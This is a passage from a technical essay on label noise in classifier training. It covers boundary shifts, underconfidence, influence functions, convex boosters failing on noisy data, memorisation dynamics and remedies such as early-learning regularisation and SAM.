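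Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove when the top class stays the same under label noise, for any number of classes. If no input is ambiguous, it stays the same exactly when the true class is the most common label for every input. If inputs can be ambiguous in any way, the noise must spread evenly over the wrong classes to guarantee this. Two-way flips between cats and dogs are therefore harmless only when there are no other classes. If trucks, which nobody mislabels, are added as a third class, an image that is 55% cat and 45% truck has a target of 0.33 for cat, 0.22 for dog and 0.45 for truck. Truck is now the top class, so the boundary between cats and trucks has moved even though no annotator confused the two.

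For unambiguous inputs, the highest tolerable noise rate depends on how many wrong classes share the errors. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, call this number the spread, *s*, and put the limit at s/(s+1). Symmetric noise spreads errors evenly over all K−1 wrong classes, so its limit is (K−1)/K. When all of a class's errors fall in one other class, as in the usual CIFAR-100 noise recipe, the limit is 50%, however many classes there are.

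Noise that depends on the image can reduce accuracy at much lower overall rates, because the errors may be concentrated. Oyen and colleagues simulated this with small networks and artificial two-dimensional data. When they flipped mainly the labels of points far from any class boundary, always to the most likely wrong class, accuracy dropped significantly at noise rates of 10% and 20%. They designed this as a worst case, whereas human annotators are more likely to mislabel ambiguous images.

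Zhu and colleagues estimated how often real labelling errors change the most probable class. They trained one linear classifier on the "worst" human labels for CIFAR-10, 40% of which are wrong, and another on the clean labels. By comparing the two classifiers' predicted probabilities, they estimated that the most probable class is wrong for at most 4% of images. The estimate is rough because it depends on how well the classifiers recover the label probabilities, but it suggests that even very noisy human labels can leave the target's most probable class unchanged for most images.

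The true probabilities can sometimes be recovered even when label noise has moved the boundary. In the one-way example, dividing the model's probability for cat by 0.6 gives the true probability, so the boundary can be restored by predicting "cat" whenever the model's probability is above 0.3. Natarajan and colleagues build the equivalent correction into the loss by weighting the two labels differently. Someone who doesn't know the flip rates has to estimate them or tune the weights.

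### Accurate but underconfident

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the images to which it gives a 70% probability of cat are cats. Under symmetric noise, the target of cross-entropy is not calibrated. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, a model that matches the target gives no image a top probability above 0.6, even if every prediction is correct. Olmin and Lindsten prove that the noisy target is always less certain on average than the clean one and is never calibrated for the true classes. The noisy target is underconfident, because its top class is at least as likely to be right as its probability indicates.

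They illustrate this with 5,000 points from two circles, one for each class. They trained one small network on the clean labels and another after flipping 20% of the labels, both with cross-entropy and early stopping based on validation loss. On 1,000 clean test points, the accuracies were 0.992 and 0.984, but the second network's predictions were much less certain. The formula implies this, since with two classes and η = 0.2, even a point that certainly belongs to one class has a target of only 0.8.

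A larger model showed the same shift. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a text classifier with about 395 million parameters on 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled. The classifier was overconfident when trained on the original labels, but in every run with added label noise its average confidence was below its accuracy. However, the loss was not plain cross-entropy, and the training procedure rescaled the probabilities using some of the noisy labels, which could account for part of the underconfidence.

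Underconfidence matters wherever someone acts on the probabilities, for example by sending every case below 90% to a human. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. Training with mean absolute error doesn't solve it. The minimiser of that loss can stay the same under symmetric noise, but it gives the most likely class a probability of 1 for every input.

### Where the lost accuracy comes from

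One-way noise can lower accuracy even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, because the target has the wrong top class for some images. Symmetric noise below the limit doesn't change the target's top class. If it lowers accuracy, the trained model must have failed to match the target, because of too little data, too limited a model or overfitting.

Label noise narrows the gaps between class probabilities, so chance variation in the labels more easily reverses their order, and more examples are needed. With two classes, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2η, where η is the noise rate. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) cites the classical result that the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. With ten classes, the error bounds of Zhu and colleagues imply that 40% symmetric noise would require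 only about 3.2 times as many labels, though these are worst-case bounds, not forecasts for a particular network. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) likewise reports that networks coped with very heavy noise when there were enough correct labels, but that clean labels always gave better results for the same total number.

A model with too little capacity can't give each image its own target probabilities, so fitting some images better can mean fitting others worse. The weight on each example then matters again, because a heavily weighted example can change the predictions for other images.

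Overfitting has the opposite cause. A real dataset usually has one label per image, whereas the ideal case averages over many. Training loss is then lowest when the network gives every attached label a probability of 1, including the wrong ones, and a flexible enough network can get close to that. Olmin and Lindsten describe training as first approaching the noisy target and then drifting away from it into overfitting, which would explain why stopping early helps. They assume these two phases rather than derive them, though their own networks did overfit when trained for long enough on noisy images of digits.

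Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR images also point to overfitting. They trained a linear classifier on features from networks that had been trained without the noisy labels, and its accuracy hardly fell as they added symmetric noise. But a ResNet-50 trained end to end on the noisy labels became steadily less accurate.

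## How a few wrong labels move the boundary of a simple model

Logistic regression is about the simplest classifier trained with cross-entropy. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, it multiplies each feature in the list *x* by a parameter and adds the results to get a score, θ · x. As with boosting, the sigmoid function turns the margin, m = yθ · x, into the label probability p_y. The model predicts +1 when the score is positive, so with two features its boundary is a straight line.

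A linear model's boundary is a straight line, so it can't bend around a wrong label. Moving the line to fit one example better also moves it for all the others, so the weight on each example affects where the line ends up after training, even with unlimited data.

### The influence of one example

Robust statistics has a standard tool, the influence function, for estimating how far the fitted parameters would move if one example counted slightly more. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to machine-learning models. Training ends where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. If one example gets a small extra weight ε, its extra gradient, ε∇ℓ, upsets this balance. When the parameters then move by Δ, the sum of the gradients changes by about HΔ, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The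 balance returns when HΔ = −ε∇ℓ, so per unit of extra weight the parameters move by

influence = −H⁻¹∇ℓ

Removing an example amounts to setting ε to −1, which gives a quick estimate of what the model would be like without it. For logistic regression, the gradient of one example is −(1 − p_y)yx, so

influence = (1 − p_y) · y · H⁻¹x

The first factor is half the example weight, because the model has one score instead of two logits. Koh and Liang note that this factor gives high-loss examples more influence, so outliers can dominate the parameters. They describe H⁻¹ as the "resistance" of the other examples. Influence is greatest in directions where the rest of the data varies little, since moving the parameters that way hardly raises the loss on the other examples. Each example adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to H, where p is the model's probability for either class. Examples the model classifies confidently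 add almost nothing, so they do little to resist small changes to the boundary.

To test the estimate, Koh and Liang trained logistic regression on handwritten digits and picked a test image that the model got wrong. They retrained the model 500 times, each time leaving out a different one of the 500 training images with the most estimated influence on that test image. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones.

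The estimate is less reliable when there are many features relative to the number of examples. Removing an example also removes its contribution to H, which the formula ignores. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by dividing the estimate by 1 − h, where h = p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x is the example's share of H. They added mislabelled pictures of trucks and automobiles to a training set with 2,048 features and predicted how removing each one would change the model's output for that picture. The standard formula tended to underestimate the effect, and the corrected one came much closer.

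### Wrong labels far from the boundary

The influence formula contains the feature vector as well as the weight. Suppose a model has a single feature and θ = 1, and the true class of every example is +1. In the table below, the pull is the size of the gradient, (1 − p_y)x.

| Feature x | 1 − p_y, right label | Pull, right label | 1 − p_y, wrong label | Pull, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
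| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.07 | 0.982 | 3.93 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.9997 | 8.00 |

Between x = 2 and x = 8, the weight of a mislabelled example rises by only 14%, because it is already near its maximum, but the example's pull (its weight times x) more than quadruples. The weight of a correctly labelled example shrinks much faster than x grows, so such an example has almost no pull when it is far from the boundary.

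Statisticians call an example with outlying features a high-leverage point. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, call it a good leverage point if the model classifies it correctly and a bad one if it doesn't. They took 39 medical measurements with two features, added a single point labelled 1, and moved it along a line through the data. The point left the fit unchanged when it was far out on the correct side. When it was far out on the wrong side, it drove both slopes towards zero, and the share of measurements classified correctly fell nearly to the 50% expected from guessing.

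They also proved that with *d* features, 2*d* badly placed points can push all the slopes as close to zero as one likes, however many good examples there are. The proof puts two points with opposite labels far out along each feature's axis. A model with zero slopes gives every example a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the added points are far enough out, almost any model with noticeable slopes gives one of them a loss larger than the zero-slope model's total for the whole dataset, and the few exceptions fit the original data just as badly.

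In ordinary linear regression, a single outlier can make the coefficients arbitrarily large, which is easy to notice. In logistic regression, an outlier shrinks the coefficients instead, and the problem is harder to notice because the standard errors don't become very large. Basu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016), in *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models*, found the same contrast between good and bad leverage points in the influence function, and proved that contaminated data can also undermine the usual significance tests for the coefficients.

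### AdaBoost on noisy data

AdaBoost also builds a linear score, with the outputs of simple rules as its features. From 1996 onwards, several groups reported that it could perform poorly on noisy data. The usual explanation was its exponential weighting. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) describes how even the best classifier for the clean data has a negative margin on an example with a flipped label. The example then gets a large weight, and AdaBoost chooses further rules to fit it.

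Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that limiting the exponential weights cannot guarantee good accuracy when some labels are wrong. Their result covers LogitBoost, which limits the weights, and MadaBoost, which uses a loss that becomes a straight line for misclassified examples, so their weights stop growing altogether.

Their theorem covers every "convex potential", meaning a loss φ(m) of the margin m that is convex, has a continuous slope, never increases, slopes downwards at m = 0 and approaches zero as m grows. Two-class cross-entropy, log(1 + exp(−m)), is a convex potential, as are the losses of AdaBoost and MadaBoost. Clipping the gradient of two-class cross-entropy at a lower ceiling gives another. For any convex potential and any symmetric noise rate strictly between 0 and 50%, there is a dataset that a linear score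 separates perfectly, but minimising the loss on a noisy-label version of it gives a classifier that is wrong on half the examples.

### Four points

The dataset needs only four examples, two of them identical. All have the true label +1, and γ is a small positive number:

- one "large margin" example at (1, 0)
- two "penalizers" at (γ, −γ)
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ)

The first coordinate is always positive, so θ = (1, 0) classifies every example correctly. Long and Servedio showed that a suitable γ exists for each loss and noise rate. For cross-entropy with 10% noise, γ = 0.05 works. Solving their equations for this case gives a minimiser of about (2.92, 3.54). It gives both penalizers a score of 0.05 × (2.92 − 3.54) = −0.03, so it misclassifies them.

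The next table compares this minimiser with the best model that uses only the first coordinate, θ = (3.04, 0). The losses are averages over nine correct labels and one wrong label.

| Example | Loss with (3.04, 0) | Loss with (2.92, 3.54) | Probability of +1 with (2.92, 3.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 0.351 | 0.345 | 0.949 |
| Each penalizer | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.492 |
| Puller | 0.635 | 0.408 | 0.737 |
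| Average of all four | 0.564 | 0.541 | |

The model with more errors has the lower loss because of the wrong labels on the large-margin example, (1, 0). If the model used only the first coordinate, its parameter would have to be about 44 to give the other three examples their target probability of 0.9, because their features are so small. But each wrong label at (1, 0) would then have a loss of about 44. These wrong labels keep the first parameter at about 3, which gives the other examples probabilities of only about 0.54.

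Raising the second parameter can still reduce the loss. Each unit adds 5γ to the puller's score and subtracts γ from each penalizer's, so at first the puller's loss falls by more than the penalizers' combined loss rises. Training keeps raising the parameter until the two changes balance, and by then the penalizers are on the wrong side of the boundary.

The wrong labels at (1, 0) make up only one in forty labels. Without them, the minimiser would be about (44, 0), which classifies everything correctly even though a tenth of the labels on the other three examples are still wrong. In ten copies of the dataset, with the labels flipped in one copy, exactly one label at (1, 0) is wrong. The influence function predicts that removing it would change the parameters to about (4.8, 3.4). Those parameters would classify the penalizers correctly, but the predicted rise in the first parameter is less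 than a twentieth of the actual rise. Rubinstein and Hopkins's correction adds only about a tenth to the estimate, because most of the error comes from the loss flattening out as the parameter grows.

The failure also depends on the margin γ. At 10% noise, the cross-entropy minimiser classifies all four examples correctly if γ is above about 0.057. At γ = 0.05 it misclassifies the penalizers, but only narrowly. The theorem guarantees that a bad dataset exists for each loss and noise rate, but it doesn't show how common such datasets are.

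Stopping a booster early doesn't prevent this failure. Long and Servedio rotated the points so that the bad minimiser lay along a single coordinate, and the booster reached it in its first round. They also used a different set of points to prove that a similar failure occurs when the sum of the parameters' absolute values has a fixed limit. That result is weaker evidence about label noise, because on those points the limit would produce the same mistakes with clean labels.

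### Giving up on examples

Long and Servedio also tested a version of the dataset with 21 binary features, 4,000 examples and 10% noise. A majority vote of the features gets every clean label right. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, so limiting the weights helped only a little. On similar data, Freund found that after 100 rounds LogitBoost gave the mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers weights close to the maximum of 1, and gave each penalizer a small weight.

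Freund had already designed an algorithm, BrownBoost, that stops fitting some examples. Its loss isn't convex, and it changes as a time variable goes from 0 to 1. An example's weight is a bell-shaped function of its margin. As training proceeds, the curve narrows and its peak moves from a negative margin towards zero, so an example still far on the wrong side late in training loses nearly all its weight.

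Cheamanunkul and colleagues compared the algorithms on Long and Servedio's binary data. They trained on 1,600 examples for 200 rounds and varied the margin. The table gives the test error on true labels.

| Margin | Noise rate | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% |
| Narrow | 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% |
| Narrow | 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% |
| Wide | 10% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
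| Wide | 20% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Wide | 30% | 12% | 11% | 4% |

With the wider margin, the convex losses did almost as well as BrownBoost at 10% noise, and this result fits the four-point calculation. LogitBoost was hardly better than AdaBoost anywhere, so the unlimited growth of AdaBoost's weights explains little of its failure on this data.

BrownBoost requires a rough estimate of the fraction of examples to give up on. When Cheamanunkul and colleagues set this fraction at 18% on data with 20% noise, the error on the true labels was 34%. At 22%, the error was zero. For the comparison in the table, they started the fraction at zero and raised it whenever training got stuck. BrownBoost also cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one on a hard example, because it gives up on examples based only on their margins.

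### Is the loss to blame, or the model?

Under 10% noise, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each of the four points a probability of 0.9 for +1, which classifies them all correctly. A flexible enough model can produce these probabilities, but the linear model fails because it can't. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) based their reply to Long and Servedio on this point in *What killed the Convex Booster?*. They first extended the negative result to proper losses that treat the two classes differently, which showed that the symmetry of the usual losses wasn't the cause. Then they built a boosting algorithm that works with several kinds of model and ran it on the same points with the same losses. Accuracy still fell to 50% with a linear model when γ was small enough, but the algorithm recovered the correct probabilities when it used decision trees or a nearest-neighbour rule.

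The published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), attributes the failure entirely to linear models, not to the loss or the algorithm. The 2022 version is more cautious and argues that blaming the model alone would be as one-sided as blaming the loss.

The four points are a very easy test for a tree. All the true labels are +1, so a tree with no splits, predicting 0.9 everywhere, is optimal. Even logistic regression would succeed if it had an intercept, a constant added to every score. But if half the copies of each example are replaced by mirror images, with the signs of both the features and the label reversed, the best intercept is zero and the linear model fails exactly as before. A tree would then need one split to succeed. The reply is therefore still correct, but making the linear model slightly less restricted doesn't solve the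 problem in general.

Long and Servedio had anticipated much of this. They pointed out that their construction forces a linear model to choose between many errors with small loss and a few with large loss, whereas an unrestricted model could give every error the same small loss by being equally unsure everywhere. They also cited boosting algorithms, built on a tree-like model, that provably tolerate random noise.

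Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data covers every possible input, and in their test each point has right and wrong labels in fixed proportions. A nearest-neighbour rule can then average out the errors. With only one label per input, the same rule would repeat that label even if it was wrong.

### A convex loss with equal weights

Other researchers tried to get around the theorem by allowing a wider class of losses. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, is convex but has no lower limit, so it isn't a convex potential. Its slope is the same at every margin, so well-fitted and badly fitted examples have equal weight. If the length of θ is limited, the minimiser points in the same direction as the average of yx over the data. Symmetric noise multiplies that average by 1 − 2η, which shortens it without changing its direction, so the classifier stays the same.

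Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, showed that this classifier can be useless even without noise. Their dataset again has only +1 labels. A quarter of the examples are at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ), and θ = (1, 0) classifies them all correctly. With γ = 0.05, the average of the examples is about (0.29, 0.20). It gives the examples at (0.05, −0.10) a score of −0.006, so it misclassifies half the data, with or without label noise.

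Cross-entropy would classify this dataset perfectly if the labels were clean, because it would keep giving weight to the misclassified half until the boundary moved. The unhinged loss gives just as much weight to examples that are already correct. On the earlier four points, however, with γ = 0.05 and 10% noise, the unhinged loss gets everything right and cross-entropy doesn't. Giving badly fitted examples extra weight lets a linear model correct its mistakes, but it also lets wrong labels mislead the model. Long and Servedio note that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, so their dataset, like the earlier one, is a worst case.

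### Wrong labels near the boundary and far from it

A small neural network is more flexible than a linear model but can't fit every set of labels. In *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences*, Amid, Warmuth and colleagues (2019) trained one with layers of 10 and 5 units to separate two classes of points in a plane. With clean labels, cross-entropy produced a sensible boundary. They then flipped labels in three ways: only near that boundary, only far from it, and at random.

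When the wrong labels were near the boundary, the network stretched the boundary to follow them. A point there has a p_y of about 0.5 and so only about half the maximum weight, but a small local bend is enough to fit its wrong label. Wrong labels far from the boundary start with nearly the full weight, and the network can't fit them without misclassifying correctly labelled points in between. These distant wrong labels also distorted the boundary badly, which Amid and colleagues attribute to the convexity of the loss. Convexity can't fully explain this for a network, because cross-entropy is convex in the logits but not in the parameters of the earlier layers. The evidence is also limited to plots from one artificial problem, without accuracy figures.

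The two kinds of error needed different remedies. For wrong labels near the boundary, Amid and colleagues found it was enough to replace softmax with a function whose probabilities fall off more slowly. For those far from the boundary, they kept softmax and put an upper limit on the loss. For random flips, which produce both kinds, they combined the two changes in what they call the bi-tempered loss.

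## Why wrong labels come to dominate later in training

A linear model with only a few features often can't fit a wrong label, so the label does harm by moving the decision boundary. A large neural network can fit every label in its training set, and will memorise the wrong ones if it is trained for long enough. The harm at any epoch therefore depends on which examples the network has fitted so far.

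Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard networks can fit entirely random labels. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several networks with their usual settings. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy but only 9.8% test accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, it reached 100% training accuracy and 86% test accuracy. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

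A perfect fit to the training labels is therefore not evidence for or against a network having learned the classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that these experiments show only that the architecture of deep networks can't by itself explain why they generalise, not that they fail to generalise.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. With the true labels, it got many images right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random labels, the error rate varied much less from image to image. An image is reliably easy after one epoch only if it follows a pattern that other images share, so Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns first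 and memorise later. They did not explain how gradient descent produces this order.

### How the balance shifts

The example weights give a first explanation. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives every training image the same probability *q* for its true class. A clean example then has a weight of 2(1 − q) and a mislabelled one a weight of 2q. As in the batch of ten, the mislabelled examples' share of the total weight starts at the noise rate η, so the clean majority sets the direction of the step. That share grows as the network learns the classes and *q* rises. The two groups have equal total weight when

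(1 − η)(1 − q) = ηq, which gives q = 1 − η

When 40% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples as a group contribute as much to the gradient as the correctly labelled ones once the network gives the true class a probability of 0.6. When 10% are wrong, the two groups contribute equally at a probability of 0.9.

Minimising cross-entropy with unlimited data would also give these probabilities. Until *q* reaches 1 − η, the network can lower the average loss by becoming more confident about the true classes. After that, more confidence would raise the loss on the mislabelled images by more than it lowered the loss on the clean ones. The network can then lower the loss only by treating similar images differently according to their labels, which means memorising the errors.

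In a real network *q* varies from image to image, so this doesn't happen all at once. The network may already be memorising the wrong labels on the easiest images while still learning to recognise the harder ones.

### A theorem for two clusters

Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can go through the same sequence. Their data form two clusters in *p* dimensions, centred at **v** and −**v**, where **v** is a unit vector. Each coordinate of each point has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best boundary passes through the origin at right angles to **v**. On average, a fraction η of the labels is wrong. They train the classifier by gradient descent on cross-entropy from a random starting point.

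The theorem applies when the number of examples *n* and the number of features *p* are both very large, with p/n between 1 − η and 1. With 10,000 examples and 20% label noise, that means between 8,000 and 10,000 features. The theorem also requires σ to be small, but the noise adds up over thousands of coordinates, so a typical point lies much further from its own centre than the two centres lie from each other. Nearly all of that distance is in directions unrelated to the class.

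With a probability that approaches 1 as the dataset grows, there is then a time T such that:

- Before T, every step points partly towards **v**, and the share of mislabelled examples that the classifier assigns to their true class rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%.
- Between the start and T, the weights of clean examples shrink on average and those of mislabelled examples grow.
- If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every label, including the wrong ones.

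The early part of the proof relies on averaging. At the start, the scores are close to zero and the weights are about the same, so the first step follows the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. Each clean example contributes **v** to this average and each mislabelled one contributes −**v**, plus noise that largely averages out. The average is therefore close to (1 − 2η)**v**, or 0.6**v** when 20% of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels make the step shorter but barely change its direction. As the parameters line up with **v**, the scores agree with the clean labels and contradict the wrong ones, so the weights of clean examples fall and those of mislabelled examples rise.

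To show that memorisation occurs, Liu and colleagues counted the ways a flat boundary can divide *n* points in *p* dimensions. When *p*/*n* is above 1 − η, some flat boundary almost certainly divides the points according to their noisy labels. Gradient descent on cross-entropy is known to find such a boundary whenever one exists. The classifier fits the noisy labels by using the thousands of directions perpendicular to **v**, in which each point has its own random position.

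The theorem establishes that the weights move in opposite directions and that memorisation eventually follows, but not when the mislabelled examples overtake the clean ones. In the proof, T is the moment when the parameters' component along **v** first reaches 0.1. At T, the label probability is only about 0.52 for a typical clean example and 0.48 for a mislabelled one, so at 20% noise the clean examples still have more than three-quarters of the total weight. The accuracy bound also requires σ to be below about 0.005, which leaves almost no overlap between the clusters along **v**. These constants probably reflect the method of proof more than the phenomenon, since the linear model behaved much like a deep network in simulation.

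### Changing the coefficient p − y

The deep network in that comparison was the ResNet-34 that Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. Early in training, it predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but it later switched to predicting their wrong labels.

They also followed the true class's entry in p − y, the gradient at the logits. For clean images this entry is negative, so training raises the true class's logit, and the entry moves towards zero as the network learns these images. For mislabelled images the entry is positive, so training lowers the true class's logit, and the entry grows as the network becomes more confident in the true class.

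Their remedy, early-learning regularisation, changes this coefficient directly. For each image, the method keeps a running average **t** of the network's own past probabilities, and adds a term to the loss:

λ log(1 − Σ_k p_k t_k)

The term falls as the current probabilities agree more strongly with the past ones, and λ sets its strength. In the parameter gradient, p − y becomes p − y + λg, where

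g_c = p_c (Σ_k t_k p_k − t_c) / (1 − Σ_k t_k p_k)

If the past outputs favour the true class, its entry in *g* is negative, so the added term pushes that class's logit up whatever the label is. When the label is wrong, whether the logit rises depends on λ and on how strongly the label pushes it down.

The cat photograph from earlier shows how large the change can be. The network gave it probabilities of 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for dog and 0.016 for truck. Suppose the running average has settled at the same values and λ is 2.

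| Label | p − y for cat, dog, truck | With the added term | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (right) | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 | −0.883, 0.765, 0.117 | 0.27 | 1.77 |
| dog (wrong) | 0.867, −0.883, 0.016 | 0.117, −0.235, 0.117 | 1.77 | 0.47 |

Without the extra term, the wrong label pulls more than six times as hard as the right one. Adding the term makes the right label pull almost four times as hard as the wrong one. If λ were 3, training on the photograph labelled "dog" would raise the cat logit.

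In the ResNet-34, the added term cancelled most of the cross-entropy term on mislabelled images and maintained the influence of the clean ones. The network did not go on to memorise the wrong labels, and at a stated noise rate of 40% the method raised test accuracy from 82% to 89%. Since the method changes only the coefficient p − y and not the formula for the Jacobian, this is fairly direct evidence that the coefficient matters for memorisation in a deep network.

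The method relies on the network having learned the true class early in training. If the network confidently mistook an unusual but correctly labelled cat for a dog, the same term would work against the correct label.

### Shared and individual directions

Weights alone can't explain why networks learn clean examples first. When every label is random, nearly every example starts with close to the maximum weight, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the loss took a while to start falling, then fell quickly. Large weights evidently have little effect at first if the gradients point in unrelated directions.

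Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, built an explanation around this. Similar examples have similar gradients, which reinforce one another when gradient descent adds them up. Suppose the gradient of example *a* has two parts, one that also helps example *b* and one that helps only *a*, and the same is true of *b*. The sum is

g = g_a + 2g_ab + g_b

where g_ab is the shared part. The parameters move twice as far in the shared direction as in either individual one. With many examples, the difference can be much larger. A small step lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the total gradient. If *m* examples have gradients of equal length, that squared length is proportional to *m* when they are all at right angles, and to *m*² when they all point the same way.

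To test this, Chatterjee trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST after shuffling the labels of 25%, 50% or 75% of the images among themselves. Some of these images still got the correct label by chance, so the actual noise rates were about 22.5%, 45% and 67.5%. The network eventually fitted every label in each case. He used a sample of 400 images and 600 parameters to estimate how much the clean and mislabelled images each contributed to the fall in loss during training.

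At the two lower noise rates, the clean images contributed more at first, but the mislabelled images overtook them after a few steps. At the highest rate, there were so many mislabelled images that they contributed more from the start. Per image, the clean ones still seemed to contribute more in the first ten steps, though Chatterjee calls that evidence less than overwhelming. When he randomly reassigned which images counted as mislabelled, the crossovers at the lower rates disappeared, so the difference in group size can't have produced them.

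He then changed the training by ranking each parameter's gradients across the 100 examples in the mini-batch and replacing the most extreme values at both ends with the nearest remaining ones. Replacing two or more at each end kept training accuracy at or below the share of correct labels, so the network largely stopped memorising. Replacing more values also made it harder to fit the clean images.

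At an actual noise rate of 22.5%, a mini-batch has about 22 mislabelled images, many more than the four values cut for each parameter. If all of these images had pulled on the same parameters, cutting four values would have done little. The result suggests that a network memorises each wrong label largely through parameters on which only a few examples in the batch pull hard. But it doesn't fully separate the effect of weight from that of direction, because heavily weighted examples are also more likely to have extreme values.

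Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, examined how the two groups' gradients relate to each other. In a newly initialised network, images of the same class tend to have similar Jacobians. With two classes, flipping a label reverses the sign of the coefficient that multiplies the Jacobian in the gradient, so the mislabelled images of a class have gradients nearly opposite in direction to those of its clean images. At 40% noise, the clean images' total gradient is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as large as the mislabelled images'. The sum therefore points the same way as it would with perfect labels, but the first step is a fifth as long.

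With ten classes, the clean majority has a much larger advantage at the start. The network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so each correctly labelled cat pushes the cat logit up by 0.9, while each mislabelled cat pushes it down by only 0.1. At 40% noise, the combined upward push is 13.5 times the downward one.

As the network fits the clean images, their coefficients shrink and this advantage disappears. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin measured this decline in a network trained to tell handwritten 7s from 9s with 40% of the labels wrong. The ratio of the clean pull to the mislabelled pull fell from about 1.5 to about 1 by the epoch with the best test accuracy. The loss on the mislabelled images rose until that epoch, after which both that loss and test accuracy fell. The ratio also declined in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

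When the ratio reaches 1, the gradients of the two groups cancel in the direction they share. The same happened with the ten copies of the cat photograph once the network matched their labels, and because the copies were identical, training could make no further progress. Real images differ, so each gradient also has components that don't cancel. These now make up most of the remaining total gradient, and following them lets the network fit wrong labels one by one.

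The proof covers only the stage before this point. It assumes that the clean and mislabelled gradients of each class stay exactly opposed, which is plausible for a very wide network whose Jacobian barely changes. But if they stayed that way permanently, the network could never fit both the clean and the mislabelled examples.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method designed to find parameters around which the loss is flat, but it also works well when labels are noisy. Before each step, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. In *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) studied a version that makes the preliminary move separately for each example. They found that it fits more of the clean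 examples before it starts fitting the wrong labels, and that its advantage appears at the peak of test accuracy, long before the loss settles.

In a linear model, they traced this entirely to the example weights. The preliminary move lowers an example's margin by a constant C, proportional to the length of its input, so the example gets the weight of a harder one. With C = 1, a clean example with a p_y of 0.95 gets 2.5 times its usual weight. A mislabelled example with a p_y of 0.02 already has nearly the maximum weight and gains only about 1%. In the batch of ten described earlier, treated as a two-class problem with inputs of equal length, the mislabelled example's share of the weight would fall from 69% to 47%.

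SAM also shifts weight towards clean examples in deep networks. To test whether the same explanation applies there, Baek and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 30% of the labels wrong, using two partial versions of SAM. One used SAM's altered value of p − y with the ordinary Jacobian, and the other used the altered Jacobian with the ordinary p − y.

| Training method | Best test accuracy |
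|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 52.5% |
| SAM, altered p − y only | 54.1% |
| SAM, altered Jacobian only | 69.2% |
| Full SAM | 69.5% |

Reweighting accounts for less than two points of the 17-point gain. Almost all of the gain comes from the Jacobian, the factor that the weights leave out.

This result seems to conflict with the success of early-learning regularisation, which works by changing p − y, but the difference is probably due to the size of the change. SAM's effect on p − y was slight at the settings where full SAM worked best, whereas early-learning regularisation can reverse which of two examples has more influence on training. The experiment therefore shows that a network can resist wrong labels without much direct reweighting, but not that strong reweighting would be useless.

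The Jacobian may also indirectly affect how much weight each example gets. Baek and colleagues showed that in a two-layer linear network, the altered Jacobian acts roughly like a penalty on large features and large last-layer weights. Adding such a penalty to ordinary training of the ResNet-18 raised its best accuracy to 60.8%, an increase about half as large as SAM's. They suggest that smaller features and weights keep the logits small, so the loss on clean examples never gets close to zero and those examples continue to influence training. If this hypothesis is right, part of SAM's benefit still comes from a better balance of weight between clean and mislabelled examples.

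### The order of events at high noise rates

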